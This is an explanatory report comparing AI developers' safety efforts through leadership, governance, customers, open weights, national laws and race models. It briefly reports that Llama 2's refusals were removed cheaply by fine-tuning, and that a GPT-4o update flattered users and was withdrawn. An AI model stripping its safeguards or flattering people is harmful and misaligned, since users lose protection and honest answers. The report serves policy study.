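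Leaders' beliefs about catastrophic risk do not determine what their companies do. Musk and Amodei both warn that AI could cause human extinction, but Musk's company is near the bottom of the AI Safety Index and Amodei's is at the top. However, none of the nine companies did much research on catastrophic risk while its leaders dismissed it, so leaders' belief in the risk looks close to necessary for this kind of work.

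### Founding purpose and hiring

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, who included Musk and Altman, worried about what would happen if a single company, especially Google, controlled very powerful AI. They argued that a laboratory that did not have to earn a return for investors could put humanity's interests first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

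Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that someone had to build models as strong as anyone's to study their dangers and set an example for the industry. Critics find this argument convenient because it justifies building the thing one fears. But it does commit the company to safety research, because without that research the argument would not justify Anthropic's existence.

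DeepMind started in 2010, and one of its founders, Shane Legg, was speaking publicly about the risk of extinction soon afterwards. Including xAI, four of the nine companies in the Index had founders who took this risk seriously from the start, as far as their public statements show. Those four include all of the top three. If one picked four of the nine companies at random, the chance of getting all of the top three would be

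6/126 ≈ 5%,

because there are 126 ways to choose four companies from nine and only six of them include those three.

This is suggestive, but the top three are also older than most of their competitors and have had more money and time to build research teams. xAI, which had a worried founder and plenty of money, is the counterexample.

Hiring could explain part of the difference. A company that presents itself as a response to danger attracts people who care about the danger, who then ask for staff, chips and delays. Anthropic also tries to select for this concern. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that all candidates go through a "culture interview". One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and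 that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer.

This question probably doesn't filter out many people. Once it is public, anyone can prepare the answer the company wants, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Two former employees told Mills that the question was not always part of the interview, but posts on Blind show that candidates were getting it by 2025. One of Mills's sources said that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. If his doubts are justified, the staff's commitment to safety may weaken as the company grows, even if its founders never change their minds.

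Staff who care about safety can also leave. Anthropic exists because a group of them left OpenAI, and more of OpenAI's safety researchers have resigned since 2024, including Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic the same month. These moves can widen the gap between two companies without increasing the industry's total safety research. They may also make the company that loses staff less careful, because the people most likely to object to a hasty release have gone.

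Staff departures have affected research less than one might expect. OpenAI's output of safety papers dipped in the year after it disbanded the Superalignment team, but by early 2026 it was back to its earlier rate. Anthropic's output nearly doubled in the year after Leike arrived, but one hire can't account for much of that. Judging by the number of papers, OpenAI was able to replace many of the people it lost. It is much harder to observe whether the replacements argue as forcefully for safety inside the company.

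### Who can overrule the chief executive?

Staff can only ask for safety work, so it matters who has the final say if the chief executive refuses. Developers' formal arrangements for this differ a great deal.

| Developer | Who controls it | Who could stop a release against the chief executive's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the company's board | The Foundation's safety committee, or the board |
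| Anthropic | The co-founders have 50.1% of most shareholder votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose two founders hold most of the votes | Alphabet's management or board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | In practice, nobody inside the company |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | In practice, nobody inside the company |

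OpenAI has the strongest rules. It turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after negotiating terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Those terms let a committee of the OpenAI Foundation halt the release of a model, and they require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety. But at the time of the change, almost the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

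An earlier OpenAI board did overrule its chief executive, with discouraging results. The directors fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no shareholder could vote them out because a nonprofit then controlled OpenAI. But they could not run the company without its researchers, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Many of the employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman.

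This was an imperfect test of a safety veto. Lawyers who reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. The directors also told staff very little about their reasons. A board that blocked a model and published test results showing it was dangerous might keep far more of its employees. Even so, the episode is good evidence that a board can do little with its legal powers if the staff and the main supplier of chips side with the chief executive.

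### What Anthropic's share offering changed

Anthropic's Trust had less power before the offering than its right to elect a majority of the board suggested. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the board had seven seats in October 2026. The Trust had the right to fill four, but one of those was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Because the chief executive had the deciding vote if the board split evenly, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted Dario Amodei without winning over a director chosen by shareholders.

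The offering in November created a single "Class F" share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It has 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. Lichtenberg explains the rules in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google hold shares with no votes except where the law requires them.

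Public investors therefore cannot replace the founders for spending too much or too little on safety. Investors who backed Anthropic before the offering also used to elect one director, but the founders' votes now outweigh everyone else's in that election.

Under Anthropic's prospectus, the Trust keeps its right to elect and remove most of the directors, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can together overrule it. Employees have their own class of shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

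The trustees' backgrounds support his view. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. They can tell whether the company is following its own rules without being specialists, but they will depend on its staff to explain what a worrying test result means.

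Suppliers may have gained more influence than public shareholders did. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google invested about $10 billion at the time of the offering. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance some of the payments, bought about $1 billion of stock. Neither can outvote the founders, but a long delay would make Anthropic's large computing bills harder to pay. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, yet its offer of jobs did a lot to defeat the directors.

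The offering also made it easier for Anthropic to be careful. Zinner estimates that the company kept about $117 billion after fees. Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei disclosed the delay to the company's next model. The delay shows that a listed company can slow down, but not that anybody at Anthropic can make Amodei do so, because he wanted the delay himself. Sharma's harder test is whether the people who can pause a release would still do so after the company had missed a revenue target. Anthropic has not yet faced that situation.

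### Founder control and its exceptions

Google DeepMind is the main counterexample to the idea that special corporate structures lead to more safety research. Its leaders spent years asking Google for more legal independence, partly so that a single company would not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind remained an ordinary division of a large advertising company, but it has published more safety papers than OpenAI, whose nonprofit has had formal control throughout.

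A legal purpose is also easy to drop when one person is in charge. Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form much like Anthropic's. CNBC later reported that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. The change attracted almost no attention, even though Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose.

Founder control seems to amplify the founder's priorities, whatever they are. Since the offering, Anthropic's founders have had about as much control over shareholder votes as Zuckerberg has at Meta, yet the two companies' safety records are very different. Meta's record also changed after Zuckerberg appointed Alexandr Wang, although voting control stayed the same. The evidence that boards and trusts lead to more safety work is therefore weaker than the evidence that concentrated control makes a company's priorities depend on a few people's beliefs.

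### Do business customers reward safety?

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the customer loses money and may look for another supplier. Large customers also have security staff who can test a model before the company signs a contract. A person chatting at home is less likely to notice a mistake and may prefer a pleasant answer to a true one.

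In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered people and agreed with their worst ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users, such as the thumbs-up button. This is direct evidence that consumers' preferences can pull training in a bad direction. But consumers also helped to correct the problem, since OpenAI reversed the change quickly once they complained.

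Mistral sells largely to businesses and governments, while OpenAI has far more consumers. Yet Mistral scored much lower than OpenAI on Current Harms, the Index domain where business customers should have made the most difference. Mistral's customers may care more about keeping their data in Europe and running the model on their own machines. Some businesses also want a model that refuses as little as possible, because they plan to add their own filters.

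Business customers can find out that a model is unsafe and buy it anyway. Microsoft kept offering Grok after the company found it less safe than its other models. Microsoft's customers got a warning, but most people who use a chatbot on their phones don't.

Consumers sometimes reward a company for taking a stand. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its Claude app topped the US app store charts, and Mills notes that nobody outside the company could tell whether the dispute had cost it revenue overall. Topping the charts for a while may be worth much less than years of government contracts. But if refusing one customer can bring in others, a developer gives up less for safety than the value of the contracts it loses.

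Selling to businesses probably raises spending on reliability and security, but it does not explain why Anthropic and Google DeepMind study catastrophic risks that their customers rarely ask about.

### Open weights change which work is useful

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people run. A filter on the developer's own website will then stop only careless criminals, because determined ones can avoid it by downloading the model. Open-weight developers therefore have less reason to pay for monitoring.

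Training a model to refuse requests is also less useful when the developer releases the model openly, because others can undo that training. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 by training it further on a small set of examples. Anyone with modest skill could do the same to most open models.

Other kinds of work become more valuable, such as removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with text related to biological weapons. Their filtered models resisted much longer attempts to retrain them than models with ordinary safeguards did, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. But the models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the question.

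Testing before release also matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it cannot undo the release. The tests have to be harder too, and should measure what the model can do after a skilled opponent has retrained it as well as how the published version behaves. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, for example, OpenAI trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It judged that even this copy fell short of the level of danger at which its framework requires extra safeguards.

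Open weights can explain why a developer has no system for monitoring users, but not why it does little safety work of any kind. Mistral, for instance, got an F for risk assessment, the one area where an open-weight developer has more reason to be thorough than its closed competitors.

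## How far do a developer's country and its laws explain its safety effort?

A developer's country explains part of its safety effort, but companies under the same law can differ more than national averages do. The three failing grades in the 2026 AI Safety Index went to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one letter grade. Anthropic and xAI, which are both subject to American law, were two letter grades apart.

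Strict laws do not go with high scores either. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has the most demanding law on catastrophic risk, and it finished last. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and came third, although Britain has no general AI law. (As part of Google, it also has to follow American rules.)

### What Chinese law requires

China introduced binding rules for chatbots in 2023, before Europe or the United States had any. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must register its algorithms, carry out a security assessment before launch, label AI-generated content and record where its training data came from. The Future of Life Institute lists penalties including fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, removal from app stores and imprisonment.

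Technical standards specify in detail how companies can meet their binding duties. They are formally voluntary, but regulators consult them when judging compliance, so most companies follow them. Under requirements that China's standards committee TC260 issued in 2024, a developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.

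Much of the material these rules forbid is political, such as calls to overthrow the state. Developers can use the same training methods to block requests for help with a weapon, so they have probably gained some useful skills by following the rules. But a model could satisfy the rules without anyone checking whether it can design a pathogen or evade its operators' control.

As of mid-2026, no binding national rule in China dealt explicitly with those dangers. A draft standard from Shanghai lists many of them, including biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but a later article of the standard requires tests only for help with cyberattacks. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but its regulation does not apply to the main models of Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which are based elsewhere. China's AI Safety Governance Framework recommends regular tests for loss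 of control but sets no penalties for companies that skip them.

The gap seems deliberate. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, China's internet regulator has not rushed to add binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and exerts influence through TC260 instead. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a group that promotes AI safety in China, describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

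Two recent changes affect companies more directly. In April 2026 ten government bodies issued rules that require companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports. China's top court has also published an opinion on liability for harm caused by AI. A victim of generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault, not only that the software caused harm (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The official commentary adds that providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. This gives developers of AI agents some reason to test them, because a company that ran no tests would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

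### Four Chinese developers

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework when the Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. Z.ai was the most open of the three, but only Alibaba Cloud has papers on the Institute's list of safety research. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have dedicated safety staff. DeepSeek has disclosed the least. Moonshot, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, was not in the Index, so it has no comparable record.

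None of the three published a proper assessment of whether its main model could help someone make weapons or break into computers. Z.ai did publish some of the information that such an assessment needs. Its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic uses the same test to judge how dangerous its models are, but Z.ai reported its score only as a measure of ability.

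*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Chinese companies neither test new models for dangerous abilities before release nor follow published safety policies. It calls the steps American companies take "commendable but insufficient". As far as outsiders could tell, its description of Chinese companies was fair for the three in the Index as of June 2026.

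In December 2024, however, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed safety commitments that closely mirror the ones other developers made at the Seoul summit that year, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Z.ai had also signed the Seoul commitments, and in late 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a plan for existential risk. By the following summer, the institute's reviewers still saw little credible strategy for that risk at Z.ai.

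People disagree about what the Chinese commitments mean. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls the December pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence". The commitments are hard to interpret partly because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a promise of AI *anquan* can refer to censorship and data protection as easily as to loss of control. One of the Index's reviewers dismissed such signatures as "generic and used only as a reference". The companies' conduct is a better guide than the wording of the pledge, but before late 2026 there was little conduct to judge.

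### "Complete passivity"

The Institute's harshest criticism of the Chinese companies is that they leave catastrophic risk to the government. It argues that relying entirely on official guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. It criticises Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for this in identical words and gives all three the same recommendations. This suggests that the reviewers were partly grading a national system, and that the small differences between the three companies' scores mean little.

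The reply is that Chinese companies answer to regulators rather than the public. American companies publish frameworks partly to persuade customers, journalists and legislators that they can be trusted, whereas Chinese companies have to satisfy officials, who can demand information privately and close their services. The Institute partly agrees. It says the scarcity of voluntary promises may reflect different regulatory expectations, and that it is unclear whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft government standards.

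State-linked testing fits this account. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Most of the academy's results are anonymised, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Officials may therefore know much about a particular model that the public does not.

The reply is persuasive for political content and privacy, where officials have said what they want and punish companies that fall short. It is much less persuasive for catastrophic risk, because a company can't defer to a regulator that has set no binding rules on the subject. Chinese officials may also be unable to check companies' work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that both China and the United States lack enough specialised capacity to evaluate the strongest models. A company that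 leaves testing to the regulator may therefore leave a danger untested.

### What changed in late 2026

Chinese developers began to do more in the second half of the year. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, an opinion column for Bloomberg, describes steps by five companies:

- DeepSeek commissioned an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
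- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.
- Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model. It was the first major Chinese developer to include independent tests for catastrophic risks.

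Safety reports had been rare before this. In an analysis Thorbecke cites, only about 31 of 857 model releases (3.6%) between 2021 and mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer.

Some of these steps had drawbacks for the companies. Moonshot's customers might have liked a model that was better at finding security flaws. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data used to train Hy4. Both companies publish their models' weights, so they were right to change the model itself instead of relying on filters. Alibaba's decision is weaker evidence of concern about safety, because a company can also charge more for its best model if nobody can download it.

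A new department's name can be misleading too. In August, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, formed a top-level unit for AI data and safety. The work described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is mostly finding, cleaning and generating data and checking its quality. Good data can make a model safer, but a company would need it even if safety were not a goal.

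Chinese law did not compel any of the five companies to take these steps. Officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, but companies don't yet have to obey it. Thorbecke writes that version 3.0 of the Governance Framework, released in September, explicitly adds loss of control. Version 2.0 already recommended testing for it, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

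Companies in China tend to follow drafts and official hints before they become law, so the government may still have been the cause. The dates don't show whether it was, since Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported Z.ai's staged release on 10 September, in the same issue as a warning from the AI regulator about loss of control. The companies also had their own reason to worry, because the models had become more capable. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie has said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation.

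The Chinese government has not accepted the larger argument for slowing AI development. Its foreign ministry called American proposals for a slowdown "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). A Chinese company that tests its models carefully is now acting in line with official policy, but it might go against that policy if it announced a long pause.

### Would more chips mean more safety work?

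American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and this could reduce their safety work disproportionately. A thorough set of tests needs roughly the same computing power whoever runs it. If the tests took 1% of a large American lab's chips, they would take 10% of the chips of a developer with a tenth as many. A manager already short of chips for training will be reluctant to give up that share.

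HRIC (2026), a human-rights group, cites reports that DeepSeek is developing its own chip for running models, to depend less on Nvidia and Huawei. If DeepSeek succeeds, the chip would ease the shortage. But no Chinese developer has published what share of its computing power goes to safety, so outsiders could not tell whether safety research got any of the new chips.

The chip shortage can't explain everything. The three Chinese companies in the Index had not published a safety framework, or disclosed that they had a whistleblower channel or someone who could stop a release, and none of these measures requires chips. HRIC also notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, reportedly beat the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on certain benchmarks. If Moonshot had enough computing power to train that model, it had enough to run at least some safety tests on it.

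### Why European law has not made Mistral careful

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. These developers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

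A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and run tests that are "at least state-of-the-art". The tests must be reproducible and measure what they are meant to. The code suggests several methods, including controlled trials of how much a model helps people do harm. No company in the Index had run such a trial for its flagship model.

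Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing was a poor predictor of what a company would publish. A year later, Meta had expanded its safety framework, while Mistral had none.

Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. Under the code, developers send their frameworks and risk reports to the Commission's AI Office, and have to publish summaries only where that is needed to deal with the risk. Like the Chinese companies, Mistral could reply that it answers to a regulator. But confidentiality does not explain why its models also did badly on outside safety tests.

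The strict duties may not even apply to all of Mistral's main models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Mistral Large 3 uses about 41 billion parameters at a time, so it would cross the line only after training on about 41 trillion tokens. That is a very large amount of text, and nobody outside the company can say whether Mistral used so much. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as risky, but then it has to make the case itself.

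Time is another part of the explanation. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the European market before August 2025 into compliance, and the regulator's power to fine was only a few months old at the end of 2026. A company can reasonably expect a new regulator to begin with letters and meetings rather than fines.

Mistral has also resisted the AI Act from the start. In 2023 it lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models, with support from the French government, and in July 2025 Arthur Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act. Since Mistral's leaders regard catastrophic risk as largely imaginary, the company will probably do little more than the law requires. Strict enforcement could still change that, and the Act's effect has not yet been fairly tested.

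### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal law on catastrophic risk from AI, but three states have passed similar laws for large developers.

- California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a published safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a published framework, but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
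- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require an independent audit every year, which neither of the other states does.

All three laws require a report by the time a developer releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the developer took under its own framework. A company that released a strong model with no safety information, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now risk a penalty.

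The laws leave the content of the framework largely to the company. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so it is legally safest to promise little, in vague terms. This could be one reason why four American companies have weakened their pause pledges, though competition is another. The fine is also small. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity and pressure from staff are probably stronger reasons to comply.

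### The White House Accord

In September 2026, xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that the companies were in effect told to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

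In December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls four central goals of the Accord. The deadlines were the end of that month for safety teams and outside auditors, and January for control standards and board reviews.

The deadline for safety teams will change little at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which already have them. It matters more at xAI, where the Index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Outside auditors would be new at nearly every signatory. The reviewers noted that Anthropic had "no independent audit" and Google DeepMind "no formal audit", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of the outsiders who tested their models.

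Under the Accord's deadlines, the companies will hire their auditors before agreeing on the standards the auditors will check, which is awkward. Financial auditors also depend on the companies that pay them, but they follow detailed public rules and can lose their licences if they approve false accounts. AI auditors have no such rules or licences. The Accord's audits could still be valuable if the auditors can see unpublished test results and publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

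The Accord also covers only American companies. DeepSeek and Mistral, which scored lowest in the Index, have made no such promise to the White House.

### Do laws produce research or only documents?

The American companies published their first safety frameworks before the laws took effect. Anthropic published its policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the deadline that signatories of the Seoul commitments had promised to meet. All five had signed the commitments and published frameworks by November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2025) appeared. SB 53 took effect more than a month later.

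A voluntary promise with a public deadline therefore seems to have worked at least as well as a legal duty for these companies. It failed with Mistral and Z.ai, which had also signed in Seoul. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) says that 12 companies had published frameworks in 2025, and that implementation can be mixed.

Laws may have improved the frameworks even if they did not create them. The Institute says the five American companies published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. A rough test is to compare the reviewers' grades for published rules (Safety Frameworks) and actual testing (Risk Assessment) before and after SB 53 took effect.

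| Company | Safety Frameworks, December 2025 | Safety Frameworks, summer 2026 | Risk Assessment, December 2025 | Risk Assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ | D | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D | F |

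Among the five American companies, framework grades rose by one step at two, fell by one step at two and stayed the same at one. Although the frameworks had become longer after the law took effect, the reviewers rated them no higher on average. One reason was that several companies had weakened their promises to pause. Grades for actual testing fell at three of the five companies and rose only at Meta.

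These grades can't show that the law failed, because the reviewers may have become stricter as the models grew more dangerous, and some companies had improved their frameworks before January because they knew the law was coming. But if SB 53 had greatly improved testing in its first five months, we would expect some sign of it in the grades.

There is even less evidence that laws lead to research. The four American companies on the Institute's list of safety papers published 39 in 2025 and 23 in the first five months of 2026, a rate of about 55 a year. The increase came after California's SB 53 took effect, but the law does not require research. These companies' output had also grown quickly between 2023 and 2024, before any of the three state laws existed. xAI is subject to the Californian law and Mistral to the European one, but neither has a paper on the list.

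A law could lead to research indirectly, by requiring something that nobody yet knows how to do. Most frameworks describe their danger levels in words rather than numbers, and no company has estimated how often its controls would fail. If the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 refuse to approve a framework without such numbers, developers will have to fund the research needed to produce them. If the auditors check only that the framework exists and that staff have followed it, the audits will give developers no reason to fund that research.

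## Why might competition push developers to cut safety?

Competition can push a developer to cut safety even when it would rather be careful, because caution may let a less careful rival win. If each developer lowers its safety effort because the others do or might, the result is a race to the bottom. Mathematical models show how this could happen, and in most of them it gets worse as more developers join or as the prize for winning grows. The models differ on whether one developer can help by slowing down. Their assumptions also fit some kinds of safety work much better than others.

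### Why a leader cuts corners

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

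The teams value the possible outcomes as follows:

- Winning safely is worth 1.
- A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e.
- A disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it.

Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. To win instead, it must cut its own safety to just below s − D, which gives it an expected value of almost s − D. It will hold back only if

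(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which means s ≤ D/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can take every precaution.

Both teams are worse off as a result. In the first example, the leader can expect 0.4 and the runner-up 0.2. If the leader took every precaution and still won, the leader would get 1 and the runner-up 0.5. But the runner-up would then do better by cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning, so the leader can't risk taking every precaution.

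The 60% risk is also the lowest that competition allows in this example. If the runner-up took no precautions, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead. That would be a strange choice for the runner-up, because a disaster would be certain if it won.

Developers can change their level of enmity. In its charter, OpenAI pledged to help a safety-minded rival that was close to AGI, which in this model's terms was a promise of low enmity.

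### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues model an AI race in which each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, teams differ so much in capability that cutting safety seldom changes who wins, but when μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by cutting safety.

With n teams, the leader is ahead by μ/(n + 1) on average. If μ is no greater than e, the average risk of disaster is therefore

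1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

When μ equals e, that is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead.

The result on information is more surprising. These figures for the risk of disaster follow from the formulas in the paper:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
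|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. Teams without this knowledge have neither reason, so they all choose the same moderate level of safety. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the numbers used, as the last row shows.

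Extra teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption that a team does not know its own capability by arguing that developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is, so they can't tell how close they are to solving it. That was a fair description in 2013. Developers now publish their models' test results, so the case in which every team knows its own and its rivals' capabilities is probably closer to the truth.

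### Short races and long ones

The teams in that model choose only once, whereas *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds. A careful developer moves forward one step per round and spends a little on precautions. A careless one moves v steps (v > 1) but runs a risk p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers receive some income each round, and there is a large prize at the end. They tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning most rather than calculate the best one.

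In a short race the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two careful developers would share the prize. Two careless ones would also share it, but they would reach it v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Careful development is therefore better for both if

p > 1 − 1/v.

But it will spread only if careful developers also hold their own against careless ones. A careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful one and half against another careless one, which is three times as much in total, v times as fast. Careful development therefore spreads only if

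p > 1 − 1/(3v).

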